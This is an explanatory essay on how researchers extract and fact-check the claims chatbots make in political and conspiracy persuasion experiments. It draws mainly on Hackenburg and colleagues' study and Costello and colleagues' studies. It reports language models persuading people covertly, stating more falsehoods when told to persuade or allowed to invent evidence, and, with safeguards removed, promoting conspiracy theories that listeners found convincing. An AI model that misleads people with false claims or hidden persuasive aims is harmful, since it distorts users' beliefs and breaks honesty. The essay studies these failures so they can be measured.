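# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models in persuasion experiments

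## What a persuasion experiment is and why its claims are checked

A persuasion experiment with a language model is a study in which people hold a written conversation with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The researchers ask for each person's opinion before and after the conversation and use the answers to estimate how persuasive the chatbot was. The language model behind the chatbot is software that has learned from a very large body of text to write fluent replies on almost any subject, but some of those replies contain false statements. Researchers have therefore also begun to measure how many factual claims the model makes and how many of them are true. A claim here is a single statement of fact that somebody could check against evidence, such as "the country's emissions fell by half in thirty years", and not a value judgment such as "we owe it to our grandchildren to cut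 emissions further".

### The design

A good example is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments in the UK with 19 language models and 707 political issues, to their knowledge the largest investigation of AI persuasion to date. The experiments recorded 76,977 participations by 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one study.

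| Study | Dates | Participants | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | Compare models of different sizes; collect conversations for later training |
| 2 | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | Test extra training meant to make models more persuasive |
| 3 | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | Settle open questions with the most advanced commercial models |

Suppose an adult signs up for an experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She first writes a few sentences on what she would change about the world, a task that screens out people who type nonsense. The survey software then picks a political issue for her at random. She might get the statement that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. On scales from 0 to 100, she rates whether she supports the policy,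 whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" item so that 100 always means full agreement with the statement. She also explains her view in her own words.

The software then assigns each participant to a group at random. In Study 1, participants had a 75% chance of talking with a model that would argue for the statement, a 5% chance of reading a single persuasive message of about 200 words, and a 20% chance of being in the control group. Most people in the control group also talked with a model, but about a non-political topic such as dogs, cats, office work or Android phones. A minority in Study 1 read a non-political text instead. In the two later studies, the control group shrank to 5% of participants.

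If our participant is in the persuasion group, the model has instructions to persuade her to agree with the statement without revealing that aim. If she already agrees, it must try to strengthen her agreement. The software randomly picks one of eight versions of these instructions, called prompting conditions. The basic prompt only instructs the model to be as persuasive as it can. The information prompt instructs it to lead with facts, data and research findings. The other six mostly describe techniques from the study of political campaigning, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

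The conversation lasts two to ten turns. Participants earn their fixed fee after two turns and can stop there, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants answer the same three questions again, say why their views did or didn't change, rate the conversation, and read a debriefing on what the study was about.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final attitude in the persuasion group and the average final attitude in the control group. To make the estimate more precise, Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for where each person started. In its simplest form the calculation is a regression:

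final attitude = *a* + *τ* × *T* + *b* × starting attitude + error

Here *T* is 1 for someone in the persuasion group and 0 for someone in the control group, and *τ* is the effect in points on the 0–100 scale. For the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in Study 1, *τ* was 8.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 8.9.

A control group is useful even when everyone answers the questions twice, because answers can drift without any persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with the model GPT-4 Turbo. Belief in the theory fell by 21% in the first study and 19% in the second among people whose beliefs the model argued against, but it also fell by about 1% and 3% among those who talked about a neutral topic. A before-and-after comparison alone would have counted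 that drift as an effect of the chatbot. Some later experiments omit the control group on the grounds that the drift is so slight, and instead compare people whom the model pushed in opposite directions.

Participants who drop out can undermine random assignment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after the software had assigned them to a group, with some evidence that the rate differed between groups. When the researchers reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, the main results barely changed.

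Each conversation also got a randomly chosen prompt. So if the claims under one prompt are less accurate than the claims under another, the prompt is the likely cause, just as it would be for a difference in attitudes. This holds only as far as the accuracy scores are sound, and accuracy is harder to measure reliably than an attitude reported on a 0–100 slider.

### Why an attitude score is not enough

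A participant who moves the slider from 40 to 55 on the net zero question may have learned something true about energy prices or may equally have believed an invented statistic, and her rating doesn't show which.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, so judged by belief change alone, the model was about as persuasive in one direction as in the other.

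The model's claims were less accurate on average when it promoted the theory (65.0) than when it argued against it (77.2), on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

Participants probably could not have told the researchers reliably whether the chatbot had been honest with them. In the same experiment, the model that promoted the theory made less accurate claims, but people who had talked with it rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 in the other group) and reported hearing more information that was new to them (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14). The two groups rated their models as about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that a surprising falsehood may feel more informative because it violates expectations.

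Changes in belief are also easier to judge when the subject is a conspiracy theory. Most conspiracy theories are false (a fact-check of the theories that participants named rated 91% of them false), so an increase in belief is usually a step away from the truth, and a researcher can tell this without reading the conversation. A shift in opinion on a political issue can't be judged this way. Whether the police should use live facial recognition in public spaces, for example, is partly a question of values, and no position on the slider is the correct one. The model's factual claims can still be right or wrong, and they are the only part of the exchange that can be fact-checked.

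Hackenburg and colleagues had a further reason to check accuracy, because the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which they call information density, correlated closely with persuasion in their data. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. If models persuade by making many claims that look factual, it matters a good deal whether those claims are true. They found that several of the changes that made models more persuasive, including the information prompt, also made their claims less accurate.

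### From a sample checked by hand to whole datasets

Costello, Pennycook and Rand argued that people give up conspiracy theories when presented with good evidence against them, so their argument depended on the model's claims being accurate. They relied on a human check of a small sample of claims, which was suitable for a study of one model doing one task. In 2026, Costello and colleagues wrote that earlier efforts to measure accuracy in such studies had found little evidence of falsehoods. But much of that work used models for benign purposes such as correcting misperceptions, and it would be rash to assume the same of a model told to win an argument by any means.

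A small sample also cannot support comparisons. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are accurate under one prompt and 75% under another. With *n* checked claims from each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / *n* + 0.75 × 0.25 / *n*)

For *n* = 100 this is about 6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. For *n* = 10,000 it is about 0.6 points. The formula treats claims as independent draws, but claims from one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the true error is larger. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to compare eight prompts, 19 models and several kinds of extra training, which requires a very large number of checked claims.

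The researchers collected 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. At five minutes per claim, one person would need almost 39,000 hours to check them, or more than twenty years of full-time work. So the researchers used language models to check the claims between 1 April and 18 May 2025.

The procedure has four steps. First, a model called the extractor (here GPT-4o) reads each message from the persuading model and lists the checkable claims in it. Second, another model with access to web search, the verifier, looks up each claim and gives it a veracity score from 0 to 100, with a short justification. Third, the researchers calculate the share of claims in each conversation that score above 50, then average these shares over all the conversations in a condition. Fourth, they check the verifier by having professional fact-checkers do the same work on a small sample and comparing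 the results. Here, two professionals went through 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

Other groups soon worked in the same way. Costello and colleagues had a search model from Perplexity rate 95,707 statements from three of their experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of what happens when a chatbot discloses that it is trying to persuade, reused the prompts, models and scoring rules of Hackenburg and colleagues unchanged, and cited their validation in support. Reusing a procedure makes results easier to compare across studies, but it also repeats any faults in the original.

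### How free conversation differs from a test with fixed questions

Researchers usually measure a language model's factual accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. Every model gets the same questions, and its score is the percentage it answers correctly. The accuracy scores from persuasion experiments are also percentages, but they are not equivalent to benchmark scores.

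In a persuasion experiment, the model chooses which claims to make and how many, whereas a benchmark gives it a fixed list of questions. Suppose two models have exactly the same knowledge. Model A makes five familiar claims, all true, and otherwise talks about values. Model B makes the same five claims and adds fifteen obscure statistics, of which nine are true. Model A scores 100% for accuracy. Model B scores 70% (14 out of 20), although its listener heard nearly three times as many true claims, along with six false ones. On a benchmark that asked about all twenty facts, the two models would tie. A low score in a persuasion experiment can therefore come from ignorance or from a willingness to make claims that a more cautious model would leave out. A model could also get a perfect score while giving the listener a false picture, by choosing only true claims that favour its side.

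Participants also influence what a model claims. Someone who keeps asking for figures may draw out more claims, and riskier ones, than someone who gives one-word answers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* lists the number of turns and the questions participants asked as possible sources of differences between its groups. With enough participants, random assignment balances who talks to which model, but not how people respond during the conversation, because their responses depend partly on what the model has said to them.

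Some conversations contain no checkable claims. A model that spends ten turns asking about someone's feelings, for example, may never state a fact. Both Hackenburg and colleagues' study and the transparency study exclude such conversations from the accuracy calculation, since a share of zero claims has no value. The score for a condition therefore describes only the conversations in which the model said something checkable, and the fraction of conversations that qualify can differ between conditions. Benchmark designers avoid this problem because they fix the number of questions beforehand and can count a blank answer as wrong.

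Free conversation gives researchers a record of what a model told people while trying to persuade them, which a benchmark cannot provide. A benchmark would have given a single score for the GPT-4o version that Costello and colleagues used, and would not have shown the 12-point gap in accuracy between the claims the model made for a conspiracy theory and those it made against one.

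## Extracting checkable claims from a conversation

Before anyone can check a model's claims, the extractor has to find them, and a message rarely divides neatly into statements that are either true or false. Take this invented message from a model arguing that cities should charge motorists to drive into the centre:

> I understand your worry about cost. But Westhaven and Milbrook both introduced this charge in 2019, and traffic in each city fell by a third. As I said, it also cut hospital admissions for asthma. Some studies suggest that shops gained customers. Without a charge, congestion will double by 2040. Traffic fell by a third! Don't our children deserve cleaner air?

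Suppose we know all the facts. Both cities introduced the charge in 2019. Traffic then fell by a third in Westhaven but barely changed in Milbrook, and asthma admissions fell in neither. A few studies reported that shops gained customers, but better studies found no gain. Even so, the message could score 33% or 67% for accuracy, depending on how the extractor divides it into claims.

### Which statements count

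In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) apply the usual test that a claim must be checkable against evidence. The model's sympathy about cost and its question about children fail this test, but the sentences between them are harder to classify.

Nobody can yet check whether congestion will double by 2040. But if the model had written that the transport ministry forecasts a doubling by 2040, a fact-checker could look up whether the ministry published that forecast. An extractor that drops the words "the ministry forecasts" makes the claim uncheckable.

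Hedged statements raise a similar problem. In our example, "Some studies suggest that shops gained customers" is true, while "shops gained customers" is false. Keeping the hedge is more faithful to what the model wrote, but it lets a model improve its accuracy score by putting "some studies suggest" in front of every claim, even though a listener may come away believing that shops gained customers.

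*DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on scoring extracted claims, warns that an extractor which treats every statement as verifiable will also pick up examples and hypotheticals, and may unfairly penalise the model that wrote them. Stories are an awkward case for persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling prompt instructs the model to tell a story about someone it recently spoke to online. A model might then write that a nurse in Leeds told it she missed her shift because of traffic. The nurse almost certainly doesn't exist, but a web search can't establish that. Extracting the statement leaves the verifier to score something it can't look up, while leaving it out means a fabrication goes uncounted.

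Some extractors must return something even when a text contains no claim. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a prompt for extracting claims from online posts that excludes opinions, speculation and interpretation, but requires a one-sentence summary of the post's central idea when the post contains nothing verifiable. That may suit a task where every post needs an output, but in a persuasion experiment it would treat a summary of every purely moral appeal as a claim.

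People also find it hard to decide which sentences contain a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators do this for 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.44 in the first practice round, although the annotators all knew the field. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements, and to 0.86 for the labels they felt confident about.

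### Splitting compound sentences

The second sentence of our message makes two statements about each of two cities, so an extractor could treat it as two claims or as four. The table shows two defensible ways to extract claims from the whole message.

| Part of the message | Coarse extraction | Fine extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities introduced the charge in 2019 | 1 claim, true | 2 claims, both true |
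| Traffic in each city fell by a third | 1 claim, false | 2 claims, 1 true |
| The charge cut asthma admissions | 1 claim, false | 1 claim, false |
| Some studies suggest that shops gained customers | Left out as too vague | 1 claim, true |
| Congestion will double by 2040 | Left out | Left out |
| "Traffic fell by a third!" | Left out as a repeat | Left out as a repeat |
| Sympathy about cost; the question about children | Left out | Left out |
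| **Result** | **3 claims, 33% accurate** | **6 claims, 67% accurate** |

Smaller decisions also change the share of accurate claims. If the fine extraction kept the shop claim but dropped its hedge, the share would fall to 50%. If it kept the hedge and also counted the repeated sentence, once for each city, five of the eight claims would be true, or 63%.

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from Milbrook, where one false detail makes a whole compound claim false. Suppose each elementary statement has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, and a compound claim counts as accurate only if all its parts are true. A claim that combines *k* statements is then accurate with probability 0.8^*k*, which is 64% for two statements and 51% for three. Splitting every claim into elementary statements would give 80% for the same text. In practice, verifiers can give a half-true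 claim an intermediate score, so the drop is less regular.

One approach is to split a conversation into claims that can't be divided further, which researchers call "atomic". FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a long text into small claims and checks each one separately. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues in 2024, adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and then rewrites the claims in a separate step.

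Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting a sentence into claims has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but an extractor could also produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Nearly all such fragments are true, so extracting them raises the measured accuracy of any text. Metropolitansky and Larson also cite earlier work in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they left atomicity out of their own evaluation.

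### Making each claim stand alone

The verifier sees a claim without the text around it, and so cannot check a sentence like "It also cut hospital admissions for asthma." The extractor has to replace "it" with "the congestion charge" and add where this supposedly happened, a step researchers call decontextualisation. According to *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, a decontextualised claim must be understandable in isolation and keep the meaning it had in the original text.

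An extracted claim can be easy to understand and still lose the meaning of the original sentence. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the original sentence describes John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor shortens it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier might then find that he opposes healthcare regulation and rate the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct.

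To test decontextualisation, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. The evidence supported only the original claim in 6.5% to 8.2% of cases, and only the fuller version in 4.4% to 5.9%. Missing context therefore made text look more accurate slightly more often than it made it look less accurate.

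In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions had supporting evidence, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. One example is the claim that "Miller has been described as an architect". The original sentence was about Stephen Miller, the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a search could confirm the short claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

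Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, keeps such a sentence only if readers would probably agree on what it means. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

An extractor that rewrites claims may also correct the model's mistakes. If a persuader gives the wrong year for a famous event, the extractor may substitute the right year from its training, and the verifier then rates a true claim that the persuader never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses this by instructing the extractor to copy claims exactly as written, even when they are implausible or contradictory. Strict copying, though, would leave the "it" in our asthma claim unexplained. The same method caps the number of claims at ten, or at four per sentence if that is lower. In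 a persuasion experiment, this cap would stop the count from rising in the messages that contain the most facts.

### How much the method matters

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on Copilot's answers to a wide range of questions. Two of these, SAFE and DnD (Wanner and colleagues, 2024), have no instructions for sentences without factual claims. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) selects, splits and rewrites claims in a single prompt, and can label a sentence as containing nothing verifiable. All four ran on the same version of GPT-4o, so the differences come from their instructions and procedures.

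| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text, and it extracted at least one claim from 97% of the sentences that the annotators had judged to contain none. Almost all of VeriScore's claims followed from the text, but it missed 44% of the checkable details.

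Claimify has the best balance in this table, but its designers ran the comparison, used a single dataset, and relied mostly on GPT-4o to judge the results. They checked samples of those judgments by hand. For example, they disagreed with GPT-4o in 5 of 80 cases about whether a claim followed from the text.

A more recent check, reported in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), found lower error rates. Two of the paper's authors read 410 claims extracted from 15 texts. Only one misstated its source, and 13 (3.2%) could not be understood without the surrounding text. But the texts were encyclopaedic, such as biographies, which tend to spell out names and dates. Chat messages often contain phrases like "that policy" and "your area", so I would treat 3.2% as close to a best case for a persuasion experiment.

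Since extractors differ this much, the number of claims per conversation means little unless we know which extractor produced it. A count of 20 in one study may correspond to a count of 6 in another. Comparisons within a study are safer, because an extractor that doubles the count does so in every condition. But they still depend on the extractor treating different writing styles alike, and a prompt that asks for statistics produces a very different style from one that asks for stories.

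### What Hackenburg and colleagues did

Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract claims from one message at a time. This produced 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message. At least 30% of the messages therefore contained no claim, and the true figure is surely higher, since many messages contained several.

GPT-4o was instructed to extract all fact-checkable claims "in their most complete form". Each claim had to keep any information about place, time and source, along with any qualification that affected its meaning. It also had to make sense outside the message, which ruled out phrases such as "the proposal". If a message contained no checkable claim, GPT-4o returned an empty list.

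The prompt does not define a checkable claim and has no rule for predictions, opinions, compound sentences or repeats, so GPT-4o had to handle these case by case. The request for complete claims favours coarse extraction, while the instruction to keep sources and qualifications should preserve a hedge like "some studies suggest". For our invented message, the result would probably fall between the two columns of the first table.

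GPT-4o was also instructed to ignore statements that are "very obvious or extremely common knowledge". Such statements are nearly always true, so leaving them out should lower every model's accuracy score. The effect is largest for models that stick to familiar facts, because more of their true claims go uncounted.

The other is the line "Just give your most truthful fact-check". It looks like a leftover from a different prompt, since the extractor is supposed to list claims, not check them. The line may have had no effect, but it is the opposite of telling the extractor to copy errors faithfully, and it could have encouraged GPT-4o to correct some claims while extracting them.

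### Checking the counts against people

The 0.87 correlation for claim counts (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90) is between GPT-4o's counts and the average of the counts from the two professional fact-checkers Hackenburg and colleagues hired. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.93 with one fact-checker's and 0.69 with the other's, while the two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78. GPT-4o thus agreed with one fact-checker better than the fact-checkers agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about what qualifies as a claim.

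This correlation is decent evidence that GPT-4o can distinguish messages with many claims from messages with few. It is weaker evidence that its counts are accurate, because differences of scale don't affect a correlation. If fact-checkers found 1, 2 and 3 claims in three messages and GPT-4o found 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be 1. Even matching counts would not show that GPT-4o and the fact-checkers picked out the same claims, or that GPT-4o worded them faithfully.

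The researchers also chose messages whose claim counts were evenly spread from 0 to 10, whereas the average message in the study contained 0.7 claims. A wide spread tends to produce a higher correlation, so agreement on ordinary messages may well be lower. Every message came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test can't show whether the extractor counts equally well for messages written by GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, two of the other models the study compares.

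Hackenburg and colleagues recognised that writing style might bias both GPT-4o and the human fact-checkers. They repeated their analyses of information density without counting claims, instead using how strongly participants agreed, from 0 to 100, that they had learned a lot from the conversation. The overall results were similar.

In the supplementary tables, Grok 3 made about 10 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 GPT-4o under prompts other than the information prompt. Yet its listeners' ratings of how much they had learned were only 0.4 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may not notice ten extra claims, or the extractor may find more claims in Grok 3's style of writing than a reader would. The validation of the claim counts included no messages from Grok 3, so it can't settle this.

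### What gets lost between messages

The extractor, GPT-4o, received only the message itself, without the participant's replies, the model's earlier messages, or even the political statement under discussion. In our example, "As I said, it also cut hospital admissions" follows a sentence about the charge, so the extractor can identify what "it" refers to. If the message had begun with those words, the extractor would have had to guess, leave the claim vague or skip it. The instruction to be specific makes a guess more likely.

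A model can make a claim without stating it in full. Suppose a participant asks whether emissions really fell by half, and the model replies, "Yes, and faster than anywhere else in Europe." The reply affirms the participant's figure but doesn't contain it. An extractor could also easily attribute a participant's claim to the model. For example, a model following the deep canvassing prompt, which instructs it to draw out and reflect the participant's views, might write, "What I hear you saying is that crime has doubled."

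Repeated claims are also difficult to count. If a model uses the same false statistic in three messages, extraction one message at a time yields three false claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe no later step that removes repeats. Counting all three makes sense for measuring how often people heard something false, but less sense for measuring how many different things the model got wrong. Corrections are a problem for both measures. If the model says 40% in one message, then apologises two turns later and says the figure is 14%, the first number still counts as a false claim.

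These losses probably differ between prompts. Deep canvassing produces messages that depend heavily on what the participant has just said, while the information prompt calls for specific studies and data, which are easier to understand without the rest of the conversation. Extraction could therefore account for part of any difference in claim counts or accuracy between the two prompts.

One remedy is to show the extractor more of the conversation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does this for answers to questions, using a prompt that gives the extractor the question, an excerpt from the answer and one target sentence. The extractor lists claims only from the target sentence. In a dialogue, the earlier turns would serve as the excerpt and the newest message as the target. The extractor could then work out what "it" and "as I said" refer to, and could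 flag repeated claims if the researchers asked it to.

Extra context can also end up in the claims themselves. Metropolitansky and Larson note that SAFE, which uses the entire answer when it rewrites a claim, may add information from well outside the original sentence. A sensible test would be to extract claims from a few hundred persuasive conversations with and without the extra context, have people check the differences, and see whether the two sets of claims differ more under some prompts than others.

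## Rating each claim for truth

Once the extractor has turned a conversation into a list of stand-alone claims, the verifier gives each one a numerical rating. Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web before it answers. It rated nearly 10,000 claims a day. No team could read more than a small fraction of the explanations that came with those ratings, so the measurement depends a good deal on how the verifier handles a typical claim.

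### One claim, step by step

A model arguing for net zero might well claim, "The UK's greenhouse gas emissions have fallen by half since 1990." A program adds this claim to the end of a fixed set of instructions and sends the text to the verifier. The verifier does not receive the conversation or the name of the model that made the claim.

The verifier turns the claim into a search query, perhaps "UK greenhouse gas emissions percentage change since 1990", and retrieves text from several web pages. These might include a government statistical release, a newspaper article and a campaign group's briefing. A setting called search context size controls how much of this text the model receives. The researchers set it to "high", the largest value.

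For this claim, the verifier might then return a score of 95, explain that official figures show a fall of slightly more than half, and link to the statistical release.

The verifier's instructions are to act as an expert fact-checker and rate how true the claim is overall on the 0–100 scale, using its own knowledge and trustworthy online sources. It must cite sources and briefly explain its reasoning. If a claim mentions the UK, the verifier must check it against facts about the UK, not the US. The rule matters because a search in English returns many American pages, and American emissions have fallen far less than British ones since 1990.

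The required format has only two fields, a whole number and an explanation, so there is no separate field for the links. The bigger difficulty is that the instructions define only the two ends of the scale and don't specify the date on which a claim has to be true or how close a rounded figure has to be. The verifier also has no way to answer "I can't tell".

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a model tells a participant that a council in the north of England surveyed its residents in 2019 and found 62% in favour of a clean air zone. The survey may be real but exist only as a PDF that no search engine has indexed. The verifier finds nothing but must still score the claim. A low score would treat missing evidence as evidence of falsehood, and so would a 50, because only claims that score above 50 count as accurate.

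This can create a difference between prompts where none exists. Suppose 85% of a model's claims are true under each of two prompts, and the verifier rates correctly every claim that it can look up but gives 50 or less to every claim that it can't. If *u* is the share of claims that it can't look up, the measured share of accurate claims is

(1 − *u*) × 85%

If *u* is 5% under the first prompt and 20% under the second, the measured shares are 81% and 68%. The model looks 13 points less accurate under the second prompt, although it was equally truthful under both.

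The information prompt makes this a real worry because it tells the model to focus on new information the listener is unlikely to know and to cite specific studies, which is likely to produce claims that are hard to look up. The social norms prompt has a milder version of the same problem, since it tells the model to give statistics on local support where possible. Agreement between human fact-checkers and the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because both may fail to find the same source.

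The verifier can also rate false claims too highly. Since it may draw on its own knowledge, it could give an invented survey a 70 because the result sounds like those of real surveys. One result from the second study is compatible with this. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, that it was free to make up evidence, the share of its claims rated inaccurate was only 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Perhaps the model rarely made up evidence, or perhaps it did and the verifier missed many of the inventions. Adding a few hundred deliberately false claims to the batch would help show which explanation is right, since the researchers would know what score each one should get.

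For claims that can't be looked up, researchers could let the verifier rate them "not enough evidence" and report how often it does so under each prompt. Readers could then see whether accuracy fell because the verifier contradicted more claims or because it found too little evidence to judge them.

### When sources disagree

The claim about British emissions has a second problem. The official figure covers only emissions produced on British territory, and the fall since 1990 is smaller if emissions from making imported goods are included. A verifier that happened to open a page about imported goods could reasonably have scored the claim 60 instead of 95.

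Political claims often involve such choices. Whether poverty has risen depends on whether it is measured before or after housing costs, and campaigners on each side know which figure suits them. The verifier is instructed to use trustworthy sources but decides for itself which ones qualify. If it prefers sources that lean towards one party, it will give lower scores to claims that favour the other.

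Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an AI fact-checker found more inaccurate claims from the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates in all three countries. The fact-checker had been validated against professional fact-checkers, but a sceptic could accuse both of trusting left-leaning sources. The researchers therefore also had politically balanced groups of laypeople assess the claims, and these groups confirmed the difference.

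A slant in the verifier's sources would not automatically carry over to a group of laypeople with equal numbers from the right and the left, so such a group is a good check. But laypeople know little about most policy details, and a balanced group can still share a mistake that both sides picked up from the same news coverage.

### Dates and rounding

One of the ten issues in the first part of Hackenburg and colleagues' Study 1 was whether the UK should end private schools' exemption from VAT, the British sales tax. The government ended the exemption on 1 January 2025, while the study was running. A model's claim in December that private schools didn't charge VAT on their fees would have been correct. But the verifier only began checking claims on 1 April, and by then a search would have returned pages stating that they did.

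The extractor had instructions to keep any dates, but it can't keep a date that isn't in the message. A missing date matters more the longer the delay between the conversation and the check, which was at least two months for Study 1 and less than seven weeks for Study 3. Within a study, the delay is roughly the same for every prompt, so comparisons between prompts should be fairly safe. A comparison between a model from Study 1 and a model from Study 3 is more likely to be distorted. Adding the date of the conversation to each claim, with an instruction to rate it as of that day, would remove most of the problem.

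Old statistics can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Language models learn from text up to a certain date, and they often present figures from that text as current. If a model says that hospital waiting lists "stand at" a number that was correct two years ago but has since changed, the claim is false. A verifier that finds a news article from that time may still confirm it.

Rounding usually matters little. Describing a fall of 53% as "half" should lower a claim's score by a few points at most. But suppose the claim is that "almost two-thirds" of voters support a policy, and the real figure is 58%. One verifier might score this 65 because a majority does support the policy, and another might score it 40 because the number is wrong. These scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and the instructions give no basis for choosing between them.

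### What a score of 60 means

A verifier might give the "two-thirds" claim a 60 because it has the true figure and judges the claim partly right. It might also give the council survey a 60 because it found nothing about the survey but judges that it probably exists. The first score measures how true the claim is, and the second measures the verifier's confidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' instructions allow both readings, and only the written explanation can show which one applies to a score in the dataset.

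The meaning of an average score depends on whether the scores are probabilities or degrees of truth. If every score were a well-calibrated probability, so that 60% of the claims scored 60 were true, the average would estimate the share of true claims. If the scores were degrees of truth, an average of 77 would mean something closer to "the typical claim is about three-quarters right", and we could infer little from it about how many claims are false. In the core study, the average was 77 and 81% of claims scored above 50, but we can't tell from these two figures which kind of score was more common.

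An easy improvement would be to ask the verifier for two numbers, first for how far the claim departs from the best available evidence, and then for how good that evidence is. This would distinguish a claim that scored 60 for lack of evidence from one that scored 60 for being somewhat exaggerated.

### Ratings that change from one run to the next

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and search results change from day to day, so the same claim can get a 45 on Monday and a 60 on Tuesday. These random errors mostly cancel out in an average score over thousands of claims, but not in a count of claims above a cutoff. Suppose 90% of claims are true and the verifier misclassifies 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The measured share of true claims is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. If 60% of claims are true, the measured share is 59%. Real differences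 between conditions therefore come out slightly too small, in this case 27 percentage points instead of 30.

Shifts that affect a whole batch of ratings are more dangerous than random errors, and the results from Hackenburg and colleagues may include such a shift. Under the information prompt, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in Study 2 and 72% in Study 3. Under the other prompts, 70% were accurate in Study 2 and 82% in Study 3. Both studies used a model with the same name, the same eight prompts and the same list of 697 issues. Even the smaller sample for the other prompts included hundreds of conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap.

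Something else must have changed in the weeks between the two studies. OpenAI may have altered the model it served as GPT-4.5, or participants may have steered the conversations differently. The verifier or its search engine may also have changed, in which case the same claims would have scored differently in April and in May. The researchers could easily test this last possibility by running a few hundred claims from Study 2 through the verifier again, alongside claims from Study 3. Until someone does, a difference of about ten points between models from different studies is weak evidence that one is more truthful than the other.

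### How far to trust a verifier that can search

Some of the evidence on how well such systems check facts comes from outside persuasion research. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested their method, SAFE, which also splits text into claims and rates each one with the help of Google searches. On about 16,000 facts from biographies that human raters had already checked, SAFE agreed with the raters 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and found that SAFE had been right in 76 of them. If that proportion held for all the disagreements, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all facts (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any that both it and the human raters got wrong.

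An error rate near 7% would be respectable, but biographies are an easy subject. A person's birthplace doesn't depend on a definition and won't change before the check, whereas many claims about tax or immigration are recent and contested. A verifier can also be tested on political claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged, but it can often find their verdicts online. It couldn't do that for most of the claims a chatbot makes to a survey participant, because nobody has published a verdict on them.

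A verifier that relies on its own knowledge may also miss errors made by a similar model, because models trained on similar text can learn the same falsehoods. In the core study, the extractor, the verifier and some of the persuaders were all versions of GPT-4o. This evidently didn't guarantee high scores, since the March 2025 version scored about 13 points lower than the August 2024 version, but it could still have raised the scores of both.

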